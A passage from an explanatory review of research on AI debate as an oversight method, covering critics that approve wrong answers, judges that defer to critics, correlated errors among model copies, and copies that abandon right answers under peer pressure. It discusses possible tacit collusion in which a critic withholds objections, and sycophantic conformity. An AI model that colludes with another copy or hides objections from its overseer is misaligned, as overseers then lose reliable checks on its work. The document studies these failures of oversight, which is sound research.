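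They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct answers and one for how well it identifies wrong answers. Macro-F1 is useful because a judge that approves everything can look accurate when most answers are correct. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.41 because it never identifies a wrong answer.

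The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved alone, and the change in macro-F1 when a critic joined.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
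| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Using a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap on the programming tasks, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

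In the three pairings that improved, the judge endorsed a smaller share of wrong answers, down 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about the same share of correct answers as before. The drop matters for training because a judge that endorses a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

The critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the three pairings that improved, and about equally good in the other two. The judges in those two also often stopped checking answers themselves. In a sample of correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful, which is most dangerous when the critic has approved a wrong answer.

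The critics also erred mostly by approving wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles, and seldom by inventing objections. The trained critics at Google DeepMind ended up making the opposite mistake. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that a prompted model tends to approve answers and that training with opposed rewards teaches it to attack them.

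These approvals don't look like tacit collusion. Nobody had trained the models on this game, so its rewards couldn't have taught them to keep quiet. The critics also took their positions before the proposer spoke, so they weren't giving in to its arguments. They may have missed the errors, or been inclined to trust an answer simply because someone had proposed it. The experiment did not separate these two causes.

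A model can sometimes catch a copy's mistake. The debaters solved 60–74% of problems alone, but as critics they classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. Part of this difference requires no skill at finding mistakes, since a critic that approved every solution from a solver with 74% accuracy would also be right 74% of the time.

In the three pairings that improved, removing the speeches after the opening statements left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. This result is for prompted debaters, and a reply may matter more in training, as Alice's did with the weakened judge.

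Five pairings are too few to establish which judges benefit from a critic. The original analysis found that a judge's own ability to solve the problems didn't predict whether a critic would help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

### Why the absence of collusion is weak evidence

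These experiments were not designed to detect collusion. They mainly measured the accuracy of the judge and the solver. Either can be high even if the critic withholds some objections, as long as the ones it raises improve the verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues trained one Bob to classify solutions and another to debate, but they didn't compare the two on the same solutions. A comparison could have shown which errors the classifier recognised and the debater failed to mention. They would then have had to change the debater's reward to find out whether it caused the omissions.

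The experiments also can't show whether sharing weights makes collusion more likely, because Kenton and colleagues did not train a version with separate weights for comparison. They mention that separate weights would double the memory required, and that two roles on the same weights may interfere with each other's learning. Their fixed critics can't serve as the comparison, because those critics also differed from Bob in not learning during the run.

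The results do support the narrower claim that training makes a critic concede less when it receives whatever reward the solver fails to win, even if its instructions encourage it to approve correct answers or defend wrong ones. So far the evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems with a definite answer.

These games also gave the players little opportunity to collude by overlooking each other's errors. Alice proposed an answer and Bob only criticised it, so even when she replied, he had no answer for her to attack. Debates in which both sides defend an answer would give them that opportunity.

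## Errors that copies share

A critic with a strong incentive to object can still stay silent because it has found nothing wrong. In the invented transcript A, Bob agreed that the program would run every night because he never thought of a day without ratings. A larger reward for a successful objection would not have changed his answer.

The probability that the judge hears about a flaw is the probability that Bob finds it multiplied by the probability that he reports it if he does. Within a single debate, the reward mainly affects the reporting. If Bob finds a certain flaw in 5% of his attempts and reports it in half of those, the judge hears about it 2.5% of the time. A reward that makes him report it every time raises this only to 5%.

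Over a long training run, rewards can also improve Bob's search, for example by teaching him to try an empty list whenever he checks a program. But training can only reinforce an attempt that succeeds. If Bob never finds the error, a stronger reward for objecting can only produce objections to something else, including false ones like those invented by the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study.

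### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

How much a second copy can add depends on how often the model makes the error. Suppose a model is wrong in 30% of its samples on an easier question and 95% on a harder one. In both cases, answers that copies give separately are independent random draws. The table is calculated from these invented numbers.

| | Easier question (30% wrong) | Harder question (95% wrong) |
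|---|---|---|
| Bob is right when Alice is wrong | 70% | 5% |
| Alice and Bob are both wrong | 9% | 90% |
| Most of five copies are wrong | 16% | 99.9% |
| At least one of twenty copies is right | Almost certain | 64% |

If Alice gets the easier question wrong, Bob will probably get it right, but on the harder question he will probably repeat her mistake. Voting lowers accuracy on the harder question, because the majority is wrong even more often than a single copy. A judged debate could in principle do better than a vote, since one copy with a good argument might convince the judge against nineteen others, but someone would have to run enough copies to get one with that argument.

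A model that finds a flaw 5% of the time has a 36% chance of missing it in twenty attempts. So an experimenter who asks Bob alone twenty times and hears no objection can't conclude that Bob is unable to find the flaw.

Most of the errors Bob has to catch are ones he is likely to repeat. If the two questions come up equally often, the harder one produces 0.95/(0.30 + 0.95) = 76% of Alice's wrong answers. Bob answers the easier question correctly 70% of the time and the harder one 5% of the time, so he is right in 0.24 × 70% + 0.76 × 5%, or about 21%, of the cases where Alice is wrong, compared with 37.5% of all cases.

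### What correlation does to a second opinion

Alice's and Bob's errors are independent on each question but correlated when the two questions are pooled. Each copy is wrong 30% of the time on one question and 95% of the time on the other, an average of 62.5%. If their pooled errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.625² = 39.1% of the time. Both are actually wrong 49.6% of the time, the average of 0.30² = 9% and 0.95² = 90.25%.

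The correlation, ρ, is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the copies always err together. Here it is the excess of joint errors divided by the variance of a single copy's errors:

ρ = (0.496 − 0.391)/(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.45.

The correlation ρ depends on the set of questions. If every question were like the harder one, ρ would be 0 because the error rate would no longer differ between questions, but Bob would still repeat 95% of Alice's errors. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only when the copies are also reasonably accurate.

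Correlation limits what a group can gain by averaging its answers. Suppose N copies each estimate a quantity, their errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

The average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent estimates that the N copies are worth:

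N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.906, thirty copies are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30/27.27 = 1.10 independent estimates. Two copies are worth 1.05. Adding more copies hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.10.

Correlation also reduces what a judge learns when two debaters agree. Suppose Alice and Bob each answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time. A correlation of 0.8 adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168 to the probability that they are both right, and the same amount to the probability that they are both wrong.

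| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.49 + 0.168 = 0.658 |
| Both are wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.168 = 0.258 |
| They agree | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | 0.658 + 0.258 = 0.916 |
| An agreed answer is right | 0.49/0.58 = 84% | 0.658/0.916 = 72% |

Alice's answer alone would be right 70% of the time. When Bob agrees with her, that rises to 84% if their errors are independent, but only to 72% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, the debaters agree on 92% of questions, compared with 58% with independent errors, and the judge learns much less from their agreement.

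### Measurements on copies of one model

The value of 0.906 comes from an experiment in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). Fifteen openly available models answered 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference drank. The models gave 2.51 million answers before seeing anyone else's. The paper measures errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 100,000 for a true value of 1,000 is off by 2.

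They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder that varies from one answer to the next. In the median model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance. After they removed the shared part and differences between runs, the errors of copies in the same team were almost uncorrelated. The copies' answers behaved like independent draws from a distribution centred on the wrong number.

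Averaging thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the model's answers to each question had been centred on the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%. The researchers also raised the temperature in four models, which makes the random draws more varied. The spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-copy team changed by about 1% at most.

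Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the answer key for only 5.5% of the questions. Such mistakes could make a model look consistently wrong, but there were too few to explain most of the shared error. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and this tendency explained a median of 17% of the shared error.

The result also depends on the task. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation was lower, and one model's thirty-copy team reduced its error by 21.7%. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, and none used extended reasoning. Estimates may also be especially hard to critique, since they lack the individual steps that a critic can test in a proof or a program.

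Fact-checking gives a second measurement. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 300 claims, each with a fixed set of passages to judge it by. The model judged 186 claims correctly. Taking the majority verdict from five readings, with the passages in a different order each time, raised that to 196. The vote corrected 17 of the model's 114 errors and introduced 7 new ones, so 97 of the original errors remained.

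The researchers also used copies of this model in a procedure closer to debate. Two copies proposed quotations for and against the claim, and an auditor copy judged what each quotation established without knowing which side had proposed it. The procedure produced 166 verdicts, 36 of them wrong. In 29 of those 36, the model had also been wrong when judging the claim alone. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, about ten would have coincided. In an earlier trial with retrieved web pages, all 22 wrong verdicts were on claims the model had also misjudged alone.

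Giving each copy a different role might separate their errors. Ji (2026) tested this in *More Debate, Same Evidence* by giving three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat the same claim and evidence and asking whether the evidence supported the claim. One copy was a sceptic that looked for contradictions and unsupported parts, one was an advocate that accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and one was a domain expert that checked that the evidence covered every detail. The table shows how strongly their errors correlated.

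| What the copies judged | Sceptic and advocate | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) | 0.288 | 0.927 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.375 | 0.888 |
| Text generated from retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 0.521 | 0.762 |
| Wikipedia claims with subtle edits (VitaminC) | 0.527 | 0.671 |
| Answers that may contain inventions (HaluEval) | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Four WiCE claims joined together (Composed) | 0.983 | 0.867 |

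A sceptical role made the copies' errors overlap less on WiCE and SciFact, but it hardly reduced the overlap on the joined claims. The three copies together accepted only 3.8% of the joined claims that the evidence supported. Copies that reject almost everything make nearly all their errors on the supported half of the claims, so their errors overlap whatever their roles.

The low correlation on WiCE is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether the sceptic caught the advocate's mistakes or made different ones by rejecting claims that the evidence supported. The copies also read each other's arguments before giving their final verdicts, and Ji doesn't specify whether the correlations come from before or after that exchange. If they come from after it, the discussion may have created part of the correlation.

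Rewriting the prompts left many errors in place. Ji tried seven alternative sets of prompts on 120 examples, and 49 stayed wrong under the original and all seven alternatives. In 40 of those 49, the copies rejected a claim that the evidence supported. The most successful rewrite corrected seven examples, all by making the copies commit to a verdict where they had previously abstained. The evidence was the same, so the rewrite changed how readily they decided.

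### Different models that make the same mistakes

Even models with different weights often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rates were 42% and 13%.

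Two wrong debaters agree only if they give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, so both are wrong on 9% of questions. If their wrong answers match on a third of those questions, an answer they agree on is right in 0.49/(0.49 + 0.03) = 94% of cases. If they match on 60%, this falls to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.054) = 90%. Agreement is still better evidence than on a yes/no question, where any two wrong answers are the same. The figure falls further if the models tend to miss the same questions.

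Kim and colleagues found that models shared errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture, or were more accurate. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy, since two models that both answer a question correctly would be counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Comparing capable models requires a correction, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. The correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

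(observed agreement − agreement by chance)/(1 − agreement by chance).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure, called error consistency, by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" warns that as models improve, people may rely more on AI oversight because the models' mistakes are harder to find, even as different models increasingly make the same mistakes. Copies of one model are already as similar as two models can be, so this trend mainly threatens debates that rely on different models to raise objections the others would miss.

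Shared errors also affect the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If Alice and Bob share an error with the judge, none of the three has a reason to question it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a smaller model from the same Gemini family as the debaters.

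Models can also make the same errors because they apply the same standard of evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.78 between a larger Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size from Google, compared with 0.52 between the larger and smaller Qwen models. Both larger models were wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. They often answered that there was not enough information where the human annotators had accepted the evidence. In one case, a passage described two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque but didn't name them, and neither larger model accepted it as support for a claim that named them. A critic with the same strict standard would not have challenged that verdict.

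*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found similarly strong correlations in forecasting. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes the researcher already knew, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

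Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on the same questions, two answers correlated at 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula for N_eff, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower. Mixing models, one proposed remedy, therefore reduces shared error but leaves errors far from independent.

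### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's work

These correlations are mostly between answers or verdicts that models reached separately. A critic instead reads a proposed answer and looks for a flaw in it. A model may do this better with someone else's answer than with its own.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. Either it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or it appeared in a message from the user. One such error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. Tsui measured the difference as

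blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply)/(share corrected in the user's message).

On very simple questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own, a blind spot of 57%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over all three sets of questions across 14 openly available models without extended reasoning. Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the error was identical in both positions.

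Tsui attributes this blind spot mainly to training data, in which the writer of a reply seldom stops to correct a mistake. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Tsui also computed the average difference between a model's activations when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the state for a user's error made two models correct more errors in their own replies.

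In a judged debate, Bob reads Alice's solution as someone else's text, so he could catch an error that he would have missed in his own reply, even though they share the same weights. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly overcome this blind spot for that reason.

However, the models had not made most of the errors in this test themselves. For one set of school mathematics problems, Tsui had GPT-4.1 insert the mistakes. When three small models were shown their own natural errors as if a user had made them, they reached the correct answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. The gap between the two results fits the distinction between errors that vary and errors that repeat, because a model would rarely make many of the inserted errors itself, while its own errors come disproportionately from questions it usually gets wrong.

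A debate critic may do better than 4.3–10.8%, because it is told to look for false steps and doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Tsui's models had no such instructions, and they gave only their single most probable answer, so random sampling couldn't produce a correct one by luck. Elasky and colleagues' critics, which were much larger models, sometimes caught a copy's mistakes.

Current models may also benefit less from seeing an error presented as someone else's. Tsui found that models trained to reason at length corrected errors in their own replies about as often as errors in a user's, and some did so slightly more often. A second copy of such a model therefore has to add something besides reading the text as someone else's, such as a new random search or instructions to test different cases.

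The judge can infer more from a critic's silence if the critic would have found more of the other debater's errors. Suppose 70% of Alice's answers are right, and Bob, the critic, reports every error he finds and never objects to a correct answer. If he finds 70% of her errors, an answer he accepts is right with probability 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 89%. If he finds only 10%, the probability is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 72%, barely above the 70% without him. Bob is honest in both cases, so changing his reward for reporting would not raise the lower figure.

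Shared weights are less of a problem for the objections Bob does raise. If he names an input that crashes Alice's program, the judge can run the program on it, and the result doesn't depend on how correlated the copies' errors are.

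## Discussions that aim at agreement

A copy that has found the right answer can give it up after reading what the other copies wrote. A reward for winning would discourage this, but discussions that aim at agreement usually don't have one. Two mathematical models explain why such discussions may produce agreement without bringing the copies any closer to the truth.

### One round of discussion in numbers

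*Debate or Vote* represents a copy's belief as a number of points for each possible answer. A copy with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, the copy adds one point to an answer for each participant that gave it, including itself.

Suppose three copies all start with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. The table shows how one round can change each copy's belief.

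| Copies that answer correctly | Probability | Points afterwards (right, wrong) | New chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |

On average, the new chance is 0.216 × 0.75 + 0.432 × 0.625 + 0.288 × 0.5 + 0.064 × 0.375 = 0.60, the same as before the round. This also holds for other numbers. If a copy has S points in total and a share p of them on the right answer, then n answers add np points to the right answer on average, and the average new share is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Any single discussion may drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many discussions stays the same.

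The result assumes that all the copies start with the same belief, which suits copies that share weights, and that a right answer earns no more points than a wrong one, however good the argument behind it. If a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one 1, the same round would raise the average to 66%. So discussion can raise the average, but only if true answers persuade the copies more than false ones do, which is close to the central claim that judged debate relies on.

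The average stays the same, but the copies become more alike because they have all read the same answers. This makes voting less accurate, since voting gains accuracy when copies make different mistakes. Before the round, a majority vote would be right 64.8% of the time, and all three copies would be wrong together 6.4% of the time. After it, the figures are 64.2% and 7.8%. If the copies had held their first belief more loosely, with 0.6 points and 0.4 points, the figures would be 62.6% and 12.0%.

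*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic result with a different model, in which a copy first infers an underlying idea, or "latent concept", from what it has read. Its answer then depends only on that idea and its own weights. Every message from another copy counts as further evidence about which idea is correct.

Suppose the copies are choosing between the right idea and a misconception, the question alone makes the misconception 1.5 times as probable, and a message supporting an idea is twice as probable if that idea is correct. If two of three messages support the misconception and one supports the right idea, the odds of the misconception become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 3, and its probability rises from 60% to 75%. If thirty messages split in the same proportion, 20 to 10, the odds become 1.5 × 2¹⁰ = 1,536, and the probability exceeds 99.9%. Each copy treats the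 others' messages as independent evidence, even though all the copies share the same weights and are prone to the same mistake.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical copies of a model grows, the chance that a round of debate changes their favoured idea approaches zero. They define a model as having a misconception if, for more than half of the questions that come from a certain idea, it rates some wrong idea as a better explanation than that one. The more participants share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy.

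The weak point of this model is its assumption that only the inferred idea matters. It leaves little room for a copy that checks a line of another's calculation and finds an error. The theorems describe groups in which messages persuade largely by repetition. To see whether real language models behave this way, Estornell and Liu showed them eleven answers and varied how many gave a randomly chosen target answer. The more often the target appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

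### More agreement, little more accuracy

*Debate or Vote* also compares discussion with a plain vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They either voted immediately or spent several rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own before voting. The table gives average accuracy when every copy reads the answers of all the others.

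| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion improved on a single copy in three of the four cases, but a plain vote did better. Longer discussion also lowered the average, as one would expect if copies gradually lose the differences that make a vote useful. On arithmetic, though, the Qwen copies got 99% right by voting immediately and only 67% after five rounds of discussion, worse than the 81% a single copy scored. The points model can't explain this result, so something besides counting one another's answers must have damaged their work.

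A comparison with voting doesn't show how the copies would have answered with the same extra time but no discussion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) added that control. Three copies of a model answered each question separately and then went through three rounds of discussion. In a matched condition called reflection, each copy received the same instructions for the same number of rounds but never saw the others' responses. The table covers multiple-choice questions that had a known answer and received a readable reply from every copy.

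| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points, inconclusive | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

The two rows show that the groups became slightly more accurate but also more often unanimously wrong. Both changes can happen together if outvoted copies join the majority. Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which the three copies first split two to one and later became unanimous. In 73–83% of these cases, the copies settled on the initial majority's answer.

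Take the earlier example, in which three copies are each right 60% of the time on yes/no questions, and suppose the outvoted copy always gives in. The majority answer never changes, so the group is right 64.8% of the time with or without discussion, but discussion makes it unanimously wrong on 35.2% of questions instead of 6.4%. Before the discussion, a reader could distinguish unanimous answers, which were right 77% of the time, from two-to-one answers, which were right 60% of the time. Afterwards every answer is unanimous, and the reader can't tell which ones started as a split.

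The effect grows with time. In the discussions that Batra and colleagues ran for twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at first ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. They also applied the previous section's formula for effective independent estimates to whether each copy was right. On the questions that the copies had first disputed, three copies were worth 1.02–1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, and 1.70–2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. So the copies' shared weights account for part of the lost independence, and reading one another's answers accounts for much of the rest.

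Models with different weights can also agree on a wrong answer after discussion. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B spend four rounds discussing exam questions with up to ten options. The three models disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. On 469 of those (23.9%), all three settled on the same wrong answer. The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law.

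Wang and colleagues blame social reinforcement, but they report no matching run in which the models revised their answers privately. Some of the 469 questions may have been hard enough to lead all three models to the same mistake separately. The figures do show that first-round answers can help warn of a unanimous error, and a system that keeps only the final unanimous answer loses that information. Of the 2,195 questions on which the models agreed from the start, 117 (about 5%) ended in a unanimous error.

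### Right answers that copies abandon

Unanimous errors are especially troubling if one of the copies had the right answer and gave it up. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna, who also measured shared errors on Fermi problems, looked for such cases in groups of ten copies. Each copy first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it read the other nine copies' answers, self-reported confidence and shortened reasoning, then revised its own answer. The group's answer was the most common one.

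Two control groups received the same kind of revision request. In one, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the other, each copy saw reasoning that copies had written about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone makes answers worse. The mathematics problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with awkwardly large numbers, and the exam questions covered subjects such as college physics and accounting. The first three columns of figures show the accuracy of the group's answer.

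| Model and task | Discussion | Private revision | Unrelated reasoning | Copies adopting the majority answer | Right answer present but not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 73.4% | 5.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 58.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 85.5% | 13.7% |
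| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 80.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 70.2% | 24.3% |

Discussion never beat private revision, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion also used two to three times as many tokens. Even the Qwen copies that read about unrelated problems did better than those that read solutions to their own problems.

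The last two columns need careful interpretation. A copy that moves to the majority's answer may be correcting a mistake, so the adoption rate isn't an error rate. Bertalanič and Fortuna call adoption the strongest predictor of how often a group discards a right answer, but the group that discarded right answers most often, Ministral on mathematics, had by far the lowest adoption rate. The exam column also reflects some luck. If ten copies each guessed among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and no voting rule could be expected to identify the right answer. A lucky guess is much less likely on a mathematics problem whose answer is a large number.

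Ministral's copies scattered after discussion, so their trouble with mathematics doesn't look like conformity. Copies that held a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others, but on average only 42% of copies gave the most common answer, compared with 55% after private revision. On the same problems, Qwen's copies converged, with 84% giving the most common answer after discussion and 73% after private revision. Qwen may therefore have reached a premature consensus, whereas Ministral reached no consensus.

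A few peers are enough to produce this effect. When each Qwen copy read only two others, it adopted the majority answer on mathematics 69.4% of the time, almost as often as when it read nine.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found similar losses. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeating every test five times. With three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 58.6% on common-sense questions, from 61.6% to 57.8% on general knowledge and from 87.6% to 84.2% on school mathematics. With three copies of the stronger GPT-4o-mini, it changed by less than a percentage point on each benchmark. Across the groups, copies changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

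Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They took the questions on which participants initially disagreed and at least one was right, and counted how often the group failed to agree unanimously on the right answer. On common-sense questions, pairs of Llama copies failed 86% of the time and groups of three failed 49% of the time.

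These rates sound worse than they are, because they count disputes still open after the last round as well as those that ended in a shared mistake, and two copies can't settle a dispute by majority. The rates also apply only to disputed questions. On the harder exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, these failures made up roughly 10% of all questions for two-copy groups.

### Why copies change their answers

Researchers often attribute these changes to preference training, which rewards answers that people rate highly. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model that has learned to agree with its user may also agree too readily with another model. Bertalanič and Fortuna hold this view, and Wynn and colleagues consider it a possible cause.

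Their experiments can't confirm it, because all of their models had already gone through this kind of tuning. The latent-concept model suggests an alternative explanation that doesn't depend on a tendency to please. Estornell and Liu compare the messages in a discussion to worked examples in a prompt, whose pattern a language model tends to continue. If this explanation is right, a base model, which has learned only to continue text, should also follow a majority. The clearest test would put a base model and its preference-trained version through the same discussions. If the base model followed the majority just as strongly, preference training could not be the main cause.

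Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), cited by Batra and colleagues, traced the effect of peer pressure to a group of middle layers in the network and found that one correct dissenter can sharply reduce yielding. These findings do not settle the dispute about training, because a dissenter would weaken a pattern in the prompt but would also give a model inclined to agree another peer to agree with.

#### Changes that need no influence

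Copies also change their answers when nobody influences them, because each new answer is another random draw. An experimenter could easily mistake this for conformity, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the two invented questions from the previous section, on which a model is wrong 30% and 95% of the time, come up equally often. Three copies answer, and each then answers again without seeing the others' answers.

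A copy that gave the right answer along with both others was almost certainly answering the easier question, and its second answer is wrong 30% of the time. For a copy that was alone in its right answer, the question was quite likely the harder one, and that figure rises to 57%. Isolated copies therefore abandon right answers almost twice as often, even though no copy has read anything from the others.

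Wynn and colleagues found that copies were most likely to give up a right answer when no other participant agreed with them, and they take this as evidence of social influence. It may be, but the same pattern would appear if copies redrew their answers at random on hard questions, and the experiment had no comparison group that revised without seeing the others' answers.

Random instability can't explain everything, however. If copies merely redrew their answers, they would keep disagreeing on uncertain questions, as most of the reflecting groups in Batra and colleagues' experiment did. Near-universal agreement after twelve rounds requires the copies to influence one another. The evidence so far suggests that both effects occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. Instability seems to explain most of Ministral's collapse on mathematics, while influence seems to explain most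 of Qwen's rapid agreement.

#### Deference and good reasons

Switching to the peers' answer can be reasonable rather than sycophantic. Suppose that a copy and its two peers are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, with independent errors, and both peers disagree with the copy. The peers are right and the copy wrong in 0.3 × 0.7² = 14.7% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.7 × 0.3² = 6.3%, so the peers are right in 70% of such splits. A copy with no other evidence should therefore switch, but it shouldn't if it has a specific, unanswered objection, such as an input that crashes the program.

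Batra and colleagues separated the two kinds of influence by editing the peers' messages. They measured how much a message raised the probability of the peer's answer relative to the copy's own answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, a bare answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and the peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied it by about 3.7. So most of the influence came from the peer's argument, though that argument could be a bad one. The effect of the bare answer is closer to sycophantic convergence, but it also includes whatever weight a second opinion deserves.

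All three models also gave more weight to a text when the prompt labelled it as their own earlier answer, which doesn't fit the idea that models always defer. They responded more to a peer's stated track record than to its status. In Qwen, describing the peer's record as strong rather than poor multiplied the ratio by about 1.75, while calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public multiplied it by only 1.08. Relying on a track record is sensible, but the copies had no way to check it.

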